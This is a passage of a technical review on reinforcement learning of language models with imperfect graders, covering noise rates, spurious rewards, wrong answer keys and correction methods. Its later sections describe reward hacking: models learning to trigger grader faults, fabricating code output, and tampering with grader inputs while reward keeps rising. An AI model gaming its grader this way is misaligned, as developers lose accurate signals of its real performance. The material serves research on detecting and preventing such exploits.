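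Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 374 problems from MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each. In some runs, the reward was the share of tests that the code passed when executed. In two others, it was the share that a judge predicted the code would pass. They then scored every trained model on 90 other problems by running the tests.

| Source of the training reward | Runs | Best score | Final score |
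|---|---|---|---|
| Executed tests | 4 | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| Qwen3 30B judge | 1 | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Qwen3 4B judge | 1 | 0.704 | 0.652 |

The model trained with the 30B judge ended 1.5 percentage points below the average for runs graded by executing tests, which is close to the normal spread between runs. The model trained with the 4B judge peaked early and then got worse, and its best score was well below those from runs in which the researchers flipped 10% of the grades at random. The model scored 0.487 before training, so even the 4B judge led to a large improvement, although some of that may have come from learning to finish within the length limit and format the code correctly.

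Both judges recognised over 90% of the correct work, but a smaller share of what the 4B judge accepted was correct. This lower precision could be partly a result of its policy's poor performance as well as a cause of it, because Plesner and colleagues measured each judge on the outputs of the policy it was training. As the earlier table for weak and strong policies showed, the same grader has lower precision when less of the work is correct. Grading one shared set of programs with both judges would separate the two effects, but the study did not do this.

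Besides having different overall error rates, the judges may have made mistakes on different kinds of code, and some mistakes are easier for a policy to learn to trigger than others. In the 4B run, the judge's rewards kept rising while the model's real score fell, as would happen if the model were exploiting the judge. But the rewards came from the training problems and the real scores from the other 90, so the model might just have improved on problems it had practised. With only one run per judge, chance could also explain some of the difference, though it is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 0.871 and 0.704.

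Plesner and colleagues point out that predicting several test results resembles grading against a rubric, because the judge makes several rulings and the system combines them into one reward. However, a computer can check whether each test prediction is right, whereas people may disagree about whether a legal memo explains a risk clearly, so a judge that predicts tests well could still grade memos poorly.

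## What training does with random grading errors

A policy can learn to trigger some grading errors, such as a judge accepting "Thought Process:" as an answer. Random errors are simpler because their probability depends only on whether the work is correct. Researchers can therefore calculate how random errors should affect training, and test the prediction by deliberately flipping correct grades.

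### From error rates to the direction of learning

Rad and colleagues worked out how GRPO behaves when the grader has a constant FPR and FNR. A correct rollout earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − FNR, and a wrong one with probability FPR. If c is 1 for correct work and 0 for wrong work, then

expected reward = FPR + J × c

where J, as before, is 1 − FPR − FNR, the difference in average reward between correct and wrong work.

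Suppose a share p of the policy's rollouts on a task is correct. The grader then accepts a share q = FPR + Jp, and the rewards have a standard deviation of σ = √(q(1 − q)). GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by σ, which leaves these average advantages:

- correct work: J(1 − p)/σ
- wrong work: −Jp/σ

The gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong work is J/σ. In the earlier example, the policy is right 5% of the time and the grader's FPR and FNR are both 10%, so σ is 0.35. Correct work gets an average advantage of +2.19 and wrong work gets −0.12, a gap of 2.3. With a perfect grader, the gap would be 4.6.

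The gap determines how fast the share of correct work changes:

rate of change of p = η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate. The factor p(1 − p) appears once because the update compares correct rollouts with wrong ones, so it requires both, and a second time because a probability close to 0 or 1 barely moves when the model's internal scores change.

Every term except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction in which p moves. If J is positive, p rises towards 1. If J is negative, p falls towards 0, and training makes the policy worse. If J is zero, p has no tendency to rise or fall and only drifts.

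In this model, as long as J is positive, grading errors slow the policy's improvement but don't change where it ends up. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps needed. The formula also fits the earlier finding that the signal is strongest when about half the rollouts pass. With a perfect grader, p rises about 12 times as fast when half the rollouts are correct as when only 5% are.

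### What the result assumes

The most important assumption is that the error rates stay constant. If they change, as they do when the policy learns to trigger errors, the formula still gives the direction of learning at each moment, but a positive J at the start no longer guarantees a good result.

The derivation also treats each task separately, as a choice among a few kinds of solution, whereas in a real network an update on one task affects the others. The policy must already solve the task occasionally, because GRPO can't reinforce a solution that never appears. The updates must also be small enough that the clipping rule rarely takes effect.

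Finally, the basic result leaves out the KL penalty, which many training systems use to pull the policy back towards the model it started from. Rad and colleagues show that with this penalty, training settles where the penalty's pull balances the reward's. A noisier grader weakens the reward's pull, so the policy settles closer to the starting model, and noise lowers final accuracy as well as slowing training.

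### A test on Python problems

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. They treated the test results as correct and flipped some at random, at separate rates for correct and wrong programs. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps, or two passes through the problems. They then measured the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on its first attempt, which was 12.8% before training.

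| J | FPR | FNR | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The change in every row was in the predicted direction. Even training with a grader that rejected 70% of correct programs improved the model, because the grader never accepted an incorrect one.

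After two passes, the model trained at a J of 0.7 had made less than three quarters of the clean run's gain. Rad and colleagues leave open whether it would catch up with longer training. A developer with a fixed computing budget would end up with a worse model from noisy grading.

The collapse in the last row was also much faster than the theory implies, since a J of −0.1 gives a gap of only about −0.2 at the starting accuracy. Rad and colleagues suggest that as the model got worse, more of its answers may have exceeded the length limit. Those answers automatically received a 0, which would have added false negatives and lowered the true J.

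### Equal J, unequal harm

Two graders with the same J can have different effects, because the gap also depends on σ. The table compares a perfect grader with two graders whose J is 0.9. The main figures are for very large groups, and those in parentheses are for groups of eight.

| Correct share of rollouts | Perfect grader | 10% false negatives only | 10% false positives only |
|---|---|---|---|
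| 5% | 4.6 (2.5) | 4.3 (2.2) | 2.6 (2.0) |
| 50% | 2.0 (1.9) | 1.8 (1.7) | 1.8 (1.7) |
| 95% | 4.6 (2.5) | 2.6 (2.0) | 4.3 (2.2) |

When the policy is usually wrong, the grader has many wrong rollouts to accept by mistake. If 5% of rollouts are correct, a 10% false positive rate raises the acceptance rate from 5% to 14.5%, while a 10% false negative rate only lowers it to 4.5%. As the acceptance rate rises, each accepted rollout gets a smaller advantage. When the policy is usually right, a 10% false negative rate changes the acceptance rate more than a 10% false positive rate does.

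Small groups reduce this difference. No rollout in a group of eight can have an advantage above 2.65, and when the policy is weak, many groups contain no accepted rollouts. When 5% of rollouts are correct, false positives shrink the gap by 44% in very large groups but by only about 19% in groups of eight.

The two rows with a J of 0.3 in Rad and colleagues' experiment fit this pattern. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, the gap in groups of eight is 0.75 with false negatives alone and 0.60 with false positives alone, and the run with false negatives improved more. Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives are especially dangerous. That is reasonable for a weak policy, but by their own mathematics, false negatives do more harm late in training. Doubling the number of steps eventually cuts the remaining share of wrong work to a quarter if the grader makes no false negatives, but only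 to a half if it makes any.

Integrating the large-group formula from 5% to 95% correct shows that either error on its own adds about 22% to the number of steps. By the same formula, going from 95% to 99% takes 2.6 times as many steps with 10% false negatives, but only 6% more with 10% false positives. In groups of eight, false negatives add about 25% to the steps from 95% to 99%, and false positives add about 10%. A developer choosing between a strict grader and a lenient one should therefore consider how often the policy already succeeds.

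### Flipping single grades or whole groups

Error rates also leave out how errors cluster. Plesner and colleagues tested this on MBPP, again with the share of a problem's three tests that passed as the reward. They flipped 10% of test results in four patterns:

- each test result separately
- all three results for one rollout together
- the results of one test for every rollout in the group
- every result in the group

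All four patterns have an FPR and an FNR of 10%, so J is 0.8 in each. The table gives the trained models' final scores, measured by running the tests without flips.

| Pattern of flips | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Whole group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test across the group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| One rollout's three results | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Single results | 0.852 | 0.864 |

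Errors that affected a whole group of rollouts did less harm than errors that affected rollouts separately. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain, but a short calculation shows why flipping every grade in a group might do little harm.

If a flip turns every reward r in a group into 1 − r, every advantage keeps its size and changes its sign. In a group of eight with two correct rollouts, the correct ones go from +1.73 to −1.73 and the wrong ones from −0.58 to +0.58. If this happens with probability f, the average advantage is

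(1 − f)A + f(−A) = (1 − 2f)A

where A is the advantage with accurate grades. At a flip rate of 20%, the average update therefore keeps 60% of its size and still points the right way. Since FPR and FNR both equal f, the factor 1 − 2f is J.

Separate flips also multiply the difference in average reward by J, but they usually increase σ too. In large groups, for a policy that is right 5% of the time, whole-group flips at a 10% rate shrink the gap from 4.6 to 3.7, while separate flips at the same rate shrink it to 2.3. For a policy that is right half the time, the gap is 1.6 with either kind of flip.

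Plesner and colleagues then varied the rate of whole-group flips for Qwen3 8B, with three to six runs per setting. They compared runs on the average of two late evaluations, which was 0.890 for the clean runs. The loss was under one percentage point at every rate they tested from 5% to 20%, 1.4 points at 25% and 2.0 points at 30%. The true losses could be larger. At 20%, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Beyond 30%, performance dropped quickly, and the average best score was 0.817 at 40% and 0.599 at 50%.

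At 40% noise, the model solved 75.6% of problems on its first attempt, compared with 81.4% after clean training. Given 16 attempts, it solved 89.4%, the same as after clean training. The noise made the model less reliable but did not reduce the range of problems it could solve.

Training looks far more tolerant of errors here than in Rad and colleagues' result, where a J of 0.7 reduced the improvement by more than a quarter. A 20% flip rate has a lower J, 0.6, yet it reduced an improvement of about 40 points by less than one point. One likely reason is the pattern of errors. Another is that Plesner and colleagues had trained on each problem about 33 times by the last of these evaluations, with new random flips each time, so the mistakes largely averaged out. An error in a real test suite would recur every time the problem was used.

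The noise also never affected one part of the reward, a 0.25 penalty for responses without a properly marked block of code. This probably explains how the model improved from 0.487 to 0.599 even with 50% of test results flipped, which makes those results useless on average.

In further runs, Plesner and colleagues tried to compare false positives with false negatives. For each group, they decided at random whether to fail all passing results, and separately whether to pass all failing ones. If only one of these happens, every rollout gets the same reward and the group has no effect. If both happen, all the advantages reverse. Swapping the two error rates doesn't change the probability of either outcome, so the design can't show which error is worse, as they acknowledge. With both rates at 20%, 4% of groups reverse and 32% have no effect. If a single random decision instead flips all of a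 group's results 20% of the time, 20% of groups reverse. The average advantage is the same in both cases, although the training signals are quite different.

A brief check outside coding used multiple-choice science questions and a variant of GRPO. Qwen3 8B scored 0.540 before training, 0.600 after clean training and 0.603 after training with 30% whole-group flips. Each setting had only one run, so the results show little more than that training can improve a model despite such noise on another kind of task.

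### Gains from rewards that carry no information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Spurious Rewards* that one model improved even when its rewards had nothing to do with correctness, a case in which J is zero and training should achieve nothing. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers instead raised it by 29.1 points.

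Rewarding any response that put something in an answer box added 13.8 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a wrong answer key added 24.1. But these rewards mostly had little effect on Llama and OLMo models or made them worse.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to GRPO's clipping rule, which Rad and colleagues' small-step analysis leaves out. The rule stops reinforcing a token once its probability has grown by a set proportion, often 20%. A token with a probability of 2% reaches that limit at 2.4%, but a token at 90% can never reach it because its limit would be 108%. Random rewards can therefore favour what the model already tends to do.

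In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit was writing Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. The model was right 60.9% of the time when it did this and 28.0% of the time when it didn't. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of responses with code from 65% to over 90%. More frequent use of code can't explain the whole improvement, because if accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, using code in every response would have raised overall accuracy by only 11.5 percentage points.

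Another possibility is that the model had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new benchmark that neither model could have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards make Qwen2.5 models recall stored answers instead of reasoning. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended, are consistent with this. Rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage there, while the alternatives changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

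*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and their absence on Llama. It also notes that the prompt format used in testing probably understated the untrained Qwen model's ability, so part of the gain may have come from the model adapting to the format. An instruction-tuned version of the same model gained very little.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both the clipping and the contamination explanations. It finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the policy's outputs are, and that the bias from clipping is too small to act as a signal. It also reports gains on models outside the Qwen family, which it attributes to the strength of the starting model.

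*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also included an instruction to solve a maths problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. The rewards carried no information, so the difference must have come from the prompt, which can draw out useful behaviour that random updates sometimes reinforce.

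These explanations can all be partly true, and none requires the model to learn mathematics from random rewards. Shao and colleagues now say that such gains do not reflect a real improvement in capability. The effect also depends on the setting, since Rad and colleagues' model gained only 0.6 points at a J of zero.

The dispute matters for any experiment on noisy graders, because a model that improves despite 30% noise might have made some of the same gains with random rewards. A control run with a J of zero shows how much, but many experiments lack one.

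### Training on wrong answer keys

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) re-examined the wrong answer keys that Shao and colleagues had used. In a sample of 20, eight of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in others the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent expression. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro, a rule-based checker and a second model as judge to remove 16.4% of the problems, which left 12,769 with wrong answers.

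They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on this cleaned set of wrong answers. On MATH-500 it scored 9% lower than the same model trained on correct answers, and the gap was similar on two competition benchmarks. It did no better than a model that earned reward just for using the answer box. It beat the untrained model when given one attempt per problem but did worse when given several.

Zhu and Kang conclude that Shao and colleagues' findings resulted mainly from correct answers in the supposedly wrong data. This is a fair objection to the experiment with wrong answer keys, but not to the coin-toss experiment, which used no answer key. For their own random condition, Zhu and Kang instead replaced each answer with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, so a response could earn reward only by matching that number. Accuracy fell 6.7% to 27.8% below that of the untrained model.

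A wrong answer key causes the same mistake every time training returns to the problem, so the error isn't random even if someone chose the affected problems at random. On each of those problems, the grader rejects every correct answer, so the FNR is 100%, and J is negative if the policy sometimes gives the keyed answer. In this case the wrong answers came from the model itself, so they were easy for it to produce, and its average reward was 149% higher than with correct answers.

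Zhu and Kang found that every level of noise they tested lowered accuracy. With wrong answers on 10% of the problems, accuracy was 1.5% lower than after clean training, and the gap grew steadily as the share of wrong answers rose.

Zhu and Kang found similar losses from mistakes people had made in BIRD, a dataset for training models to turn questions into database queries. They checked 600 of its training examples by hand and corrected 372. They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original examples and separately on the corrected ones. The models trained on the corrected examples were 5.7% to 12.1% more accurate on a test set that other people had corrected. This is stronger evidence about real errors than the experiments with flipped grades, and it doesn't depend on one Qwen model.

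### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows the grader's error rates, it may be possible to adjust the training update instead of repairing the grader. Cai and colleagues propose two ways to do this. Their backward correction replaces each reward r, which is 0 or 1, with

r̂ = (r − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

With an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20%, the corrected reward is 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 for an accepted rollout and −0.1/0.7 = −0.14 for a rejected one. Correct work averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 and wrong work averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, so the corrected reward equals the true reward on average. However, dividing by J (here 0.7) also magnifies the random variation in the reward when J is small.

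The forward correction needs only the FNR. It replaces the advantage with a fixed weight:

- accepted rollouts: FNR
- rejected rollouts: FNR − 1

With an FNR of 20%, the weights are +0.2 for a pass and −0.8 for a fail. The average weight for correct work is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, so on average the update neither favours nor discourages it. The average for wrong work is 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J. The update therefore makes wrong work less likely, which in turn makes correct work more likely.

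Neither method has any effect if GRPO then standardises rewards within the group as usual. Suppose the grader accepts two of eight rollouts. The backward correction changes their rewards to 1.29 and the other six to −0.14. The mean is 0.214 and the standard deviation is 0.619, so each accepted rollout gets an advantage of (1.29 − 0.214)/0.619 = +1.73, the same as without the correction. Subtracting the mean cancels any constant added to every reward, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any common multiplier. The forward weights also differ from the original rewards only by a constant, so standardising them gives the same advantages.

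Cai and colleagues therefore skip the standardisation. For the backward correction, they subtract the average corrected reward of the other rollouts in the group and divide by a fixed or slowly changing number. For the forward correction, they use the weights directly, without subtracting the group's mean.

With constant error rates, the FPR in the backward correction cancels when the average reward of the other rollouts is subtracted. This leaves the ordinary difference in rewards divided by J, which changes the size of the update but not its direction. The forward correction also has the same direction on average as an uncorrected update, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge for the case without clipping. But it treats individual groups differently. If the grader rejects all eight rollouts, ordinary GRPO ignores the group, whereas the forward correction gives each rollout a weight of −0.8.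 Any benefit from these corrections may therefore come from the changed scaling and the treatment of such groups, rather than from removing errors.

In experiments with an artificial FPR of 10% and FNR of 20%, both corrections brought four small models close to the results of clean training on six mathematics benchmarks. The uncorrected runs did surprisingly badly, and Llama 3.2 3B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 60.7 to 50.0. With either correction, it stayed at about 61. Rad and colleagues trained successfully with the same J of 0.7, so something other than the grading errors may have made Cai and colleagues' uncorrected runs unstable.

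They also tested errors that depended on the answer's format. The FPR was 20%, and the FNR was 5% for some formats and 45% for others. Averaged over the six benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.3 before training, 17.6 after uncorrected training, 31.2 with the backward correction and 31.9 with the forward correction. J was positive for both kinds of format, so under Rad and colleagues' model, the uncorrected run should have improved too.

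### Estimating the false-negative rate by appeal

With a real grader, someone has to estimate the error rates. Cai and colleagues estimate the FNR from the random sample of rejected answers that they have TinyV, the small judge model, recheck. If s is the share of rejected answers in the sample, then

estimated false negatives = overturned rejections / s

estimated FNR = estimated false negatives / (estimated false negatives + accepted answers)

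For example, suppose the checker accepts 300 of 1,000 answers, and TinyV examines 70 of the 700 rejected ones and overturns 10. This gives an estimate of 100 false negatives among the 700, so the estimated FNR is 100/(300 + 100), or 25%. The training system updates a running average of this rate as the policy changes.

The method assumes that the checker never accepts wrong answers and that TinyV is always right. If 600 of those 700 rejected answers were wrong and TinyV accepted 5% of them, the estimate would rise to 130/430, or 30%. An error of that size may not matter much for the forward correction, whose results hardly changed when Cai and colleagues gave it estimates between 10% and 30% for a true FNR of 20%. The backward correction was more sensitive, especially to overestimates.

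The table shows average first-attempt scores across the six benchmarks with an ordinary rule-based checker as the grader. In the appeals-only column, the training system changed the rewards of answers whose rejection TinyV overturned but did not correct the update.

| Model | Before training | Checker alone | With appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
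| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The full method beat the checker alone by 1.4 to 2.4 points for every model. With eight attempts per problem, it helped two models and slightly hurt the other two. With appeals but no correction, three of the four models did worse than with the checker alone. No run used the same unstandardised update without the FNR estimate, so the comparison doesn't show how much the estimate contributed.

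Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on data in which half the answer keys were wrong and gave it the true noise rates. It didn't consistently improve on ordinary GRPO. Models trained with it on the uncorrected database examples were still 5.1% to 16.3% less accurate than models trained on the corrected examples. The constant-rate assumption fails badly here because J is close to 1 where the key is right and zero or negative where it is wrong. A correction based on the average rate treats both kinds of problem alike, so the update still favours the wrong answer on problems with wrong keys.

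## What training does with errors a model can learn to trigger

If a grader's errors depend on what the policy writes, its FPR can rise during training. The usual argument for this has four steps:

1. The grader reliably accepts some kind of wrong output.
2. The policy sometimes produces that kind of output.
3. Training makes accepted outputs more frequent.
4. That kind of output therefore makes up a growing share of the policy's wrong work, so the FPR rises.

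An honest but incomplete patch such as `sorted(set(items))` can spread in this way just as a stock phrase that fools a judge can.

### How a rare exploit can overtake correct work

Suppose 30% of a policy's outputs on a task are correct, and the grader accepts 80% of those. Another 1% are wrong but use an exploit that the grader always accepts. The remaining 69% are wrong, and the grader rejects them all. It therefore accepts one in 70 wrong outputs, an FPR of 1.4%. With an FNR of 20%, J is 0.79.

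Now let each kind of output grow exponentially at a rate equal to its expected reward. After an amount of training T, the three kinds have these weights:

- correct work: 0.30 × e^(0.8T)
- exploit: 0.01 × e^T
- other wrong work: 0.69

Dividing each weight by the sum of all three gives its share of the policy's outputs.

| T | Correct | Exploit | Other wrong work | FPR | J | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
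| 0 | 30% | 1% | 69% | 1.4% | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 66% | 3% | 31% | 10% | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 88% | 8% | 4% | 68% | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 80% | 20% | under 0.1% | over 99% | −0.20 | 0.84 |
| 17 | 50% | 50% | almost none | almost 100% | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| 25 | 17% | 83% | almost none | almost 100% | −0.20 | 0.97 |

The exploit overtakes correct work when 0.01 × e^T = 0.30 × e^(0.8T), which gives T = ln(30)/0.2 = 17. But correct work peaks much earlier, at about 89% when T is 5.6. At that point the FPR reaches 80% and J reaches zero, and from then on wrong work gets a higher average reward than correct work. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would not notice the decline in correct work.

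Making the exploit ten times rarer at the start only delays the crossover from 17 to 28.5. False negatives matter more. If the grader accepted 95% of correct work, the crossover would come at 68. If it accepted all correct work, the exploit and correct work would grow at the same rate, and the exploit would level off at about 3% of outputs. The FPR would still approach 100%, because nearly all the remaining wrong work would be the exploit. A policy can therefore be very good even if the FPR is high late in training.

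This simplified model leaves out GRPO's reward rescaling and update clipping, and T doesn't convert into a number of training steps. In the formula from Rad and colleagues, rare outputs change more slowly than in this model, which would give correct work a longer lead. A KL penalty of strength β would stop the process at T = 1/β, so any β above about 0.06 would prevent the crossover in this example.

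The model also lets the policy choose correct work directly, but a real policy chooses an approach that may fail. If honest attempts at a hard task succeed 60% of the time, they earn at most 0.6 on average, even from a grader that never rejects correct work. The exploit's advantage is then larger than in the table.

### Arithmetic with deliberately faulty graders

Egashira and colleagues tested such errors on a task where they could always compute the right answer. The policy had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and put the result in a box. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using 64 new questions per step and four rollouts for each.

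Each training run used an otherwise perfect grader with one kind of error added. Some errors were random, while others depended on the answer's format, its distance from the right number, or whether the response contained a certain word. The table shows the share of 500 new questions that the trained models solved on the first attempt.

| Error in the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
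| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that contain `\[`, a mark that opens a formula | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that don't contain `\[` | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
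| Accepts answers within 100% of the right number | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the results into three patterns. Training is delayed if the policy improves more slowly but eventually reaches a similar level. It plateaus if the policy improves and then gets stuck well below that level, and it collapses if the policy gets worse. Random errors and systematic false negatives caused delays, while systematic false positives mostly caused plateaus or collapse. OLMo fits the delay pattern less clearly. It was still 13.5 points behind after training with half of its correct answers rejected, and the run was too short to show whether it would have caught up.

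When the grader accepted near misses, the policy learned to give roughly right answers, and the grader's false positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every rollout then earned a reward of 1, so the advantages were zero and learning stalled. The policy didn't collapse, because getting close to the right number doesn't conflict with getting it exactly right.

For Qwen, the plateaus are worse than they look, because the scores come from sampling with the same high randomness as in training. With less randomness, the untrained model already solved 53.3%, so some of the improvement in every run probably came from the model's outputs becoming less random. The "Certainly" run ended only 11 points above 53.3%.

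The FPR before training was a poor predictor of the outcome. In another test, the grader accepted near misses only above the right answer, or only below it. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the trained models did worse, especially OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that a one-sided error teaches the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

The patterns held across three random seeds for the main runs, with two other training algorithms, and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But all of the runs used short arithmetic problems and artificial errors, while real graders for coding agents may have several interacting faults.

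### Why "Certainly" stalled training and "python" ruined it

Both words earned full reward wherever they appeared, but the policy did more than add them to its usual answers. With "Certainly", it opened with the word and then did mostly sound arithmetic. With "python", it wrote code it could not run and made up the output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. They grade a sample of outputs accurately, compute the usual advantages, and average them over the outputs that contain the trigger. If four of eight outputs are correct, each correct output has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1. If three of the eight contain the trigger and two of those three are correct, the trigger's conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = +0.33. If only one of the three is correct,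 it is −0.33.

They then looked for three-token phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained OLMo model's outputs. They picked about 60 and trained a separate model for each, with a grader that accepted anything containing the phrase. Four of the phrases show the range of outcomes:

| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
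| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The first two phrases appear in ordinary descriptions of addition, so rewarding them led to a plateau. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt over and over instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was less common, and the policy stopped using it.

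That last result is a problem for the claim that training makes accepted outputs more frequent, since the grader accepted "let me verify" every time. Correct answers without the phrase were probably more common and spread faster. Once nearly every rollout passed, adding the phrase no longer increased the reward. This fits Rad and colleagues' analysis, in which training settles on whichever of several equally rewarded outputs was most common at the start.

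Conditional advantage could be useful before training because a developer who already knows the trigger can estimate it from a modest sample of carefully graded outputs. The evidence is limited to one model, with one run per phrase. Eighteen of those runs stopped early, and even the "rare" phrases appeared in about one output in 20.

Egashira and colleagues also tried switching to an accurate grader for some of the steps. Using it on one step in ten turned most of the plateaus into delays. With "python", training still collapsed at that rate, and only using the accurate grader on every second step prevented this. In most cases, the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. The faulty grader then accepted everything, so the policy learned only from the steps with the accurate grader.

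### Habits that spread without a grading error

A feature can spread even if the grader never looks for it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that a rule from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, describes how this happens. For a feature that an observer can see in the output, it says:

change in the feature's frequency = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is 1 if an output has the feature and 0 otherwise, and ω is the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive if outputs with the feature gain more probability than the average output. At the start of the worked example above, the exploit makes up 1% of outputs and earns 0.75 more than the average reward, so its share grows by 0.01 × 0.75, or 0.75 percentage points per unit of T. If no output has the feature, the covariance is zero and the feature can't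 spread.

The equation is exact, but it can only describe a change after the fact, since computing ω requires the updated model. It is useful for showing what drives the change. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic problems, each with a suggested answer from "another person". The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test.

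The grader in that experiment marked every answer correctly. But answers that followed the suggestion were more likely to be right, at least for a small model that was bad at arithmetic. Removing false positives therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy learns to solve the task in the intended way.

### When an accepted mistake fails to spread

An exploit is less likely to dominate training if the grader accepts it only some of the time. When Egashira and colleagues' grader accepted "python" responses 80% of the time, training no longer collapsed completely. Qwen got worse at first but began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the word, and training was only slightly slower than with an accurate grader. Correct answers always passed, so they earned twice as much reward on average as the exploit. Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts can remove this protection,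 because if a judge usually accepts the exploit, the majority will accept it almost every time.

The policy also has to produce the exploit by itself. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the fault in the grader had no effect on it. A deliberate search may find a grader's bug in a few queries, but the policy may still never come across it.

Some triggers are hard for a model to learn to hit. When the grader accepted any response whose length fell within a certain range, the FPR mostly stayed below 30% and the errors only delayed training. Wider ranges were easier to hit, and the FPR rose to about 50% for some of them. Ranges near 300 tokens did more damage than others, probably because the policy's answers already tended towards that length.

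Exploits in code can be even harder to discover. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the AI research group EleutherAI, describes the group's set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own exploitable grader, and a secure grader checks whether the code really works. In the easiest type, code passes if a comment contains a particular string. In one of the harder types, the submitted code can change the inputs that the grader uses to compute the expected outputs. The problem descriptions include disguised hints about the exploits.

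EleutherAI tried many variations of reinforcement learning, mainly on the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen 3. The models learned to exploit the graders very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the two graders' rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Many of the apparent exploits in that run were honest attempts with bugs that passed because the tests were inadequate.

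Models differ in how readily they use exploits after training. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. With a prompt to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35%. Without the prompt, GPT-OSS still used exploits about 25% of the time, and Qwen less than 5%. Finding no exploits in one model family is therefore weak evidence that another won't use them.

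This set mixes grader errors, in which the grader accepts a comment or a buggy program, with tampering, in which code changes the grader's inputs.

### Systematic false negatives push towards other correct work

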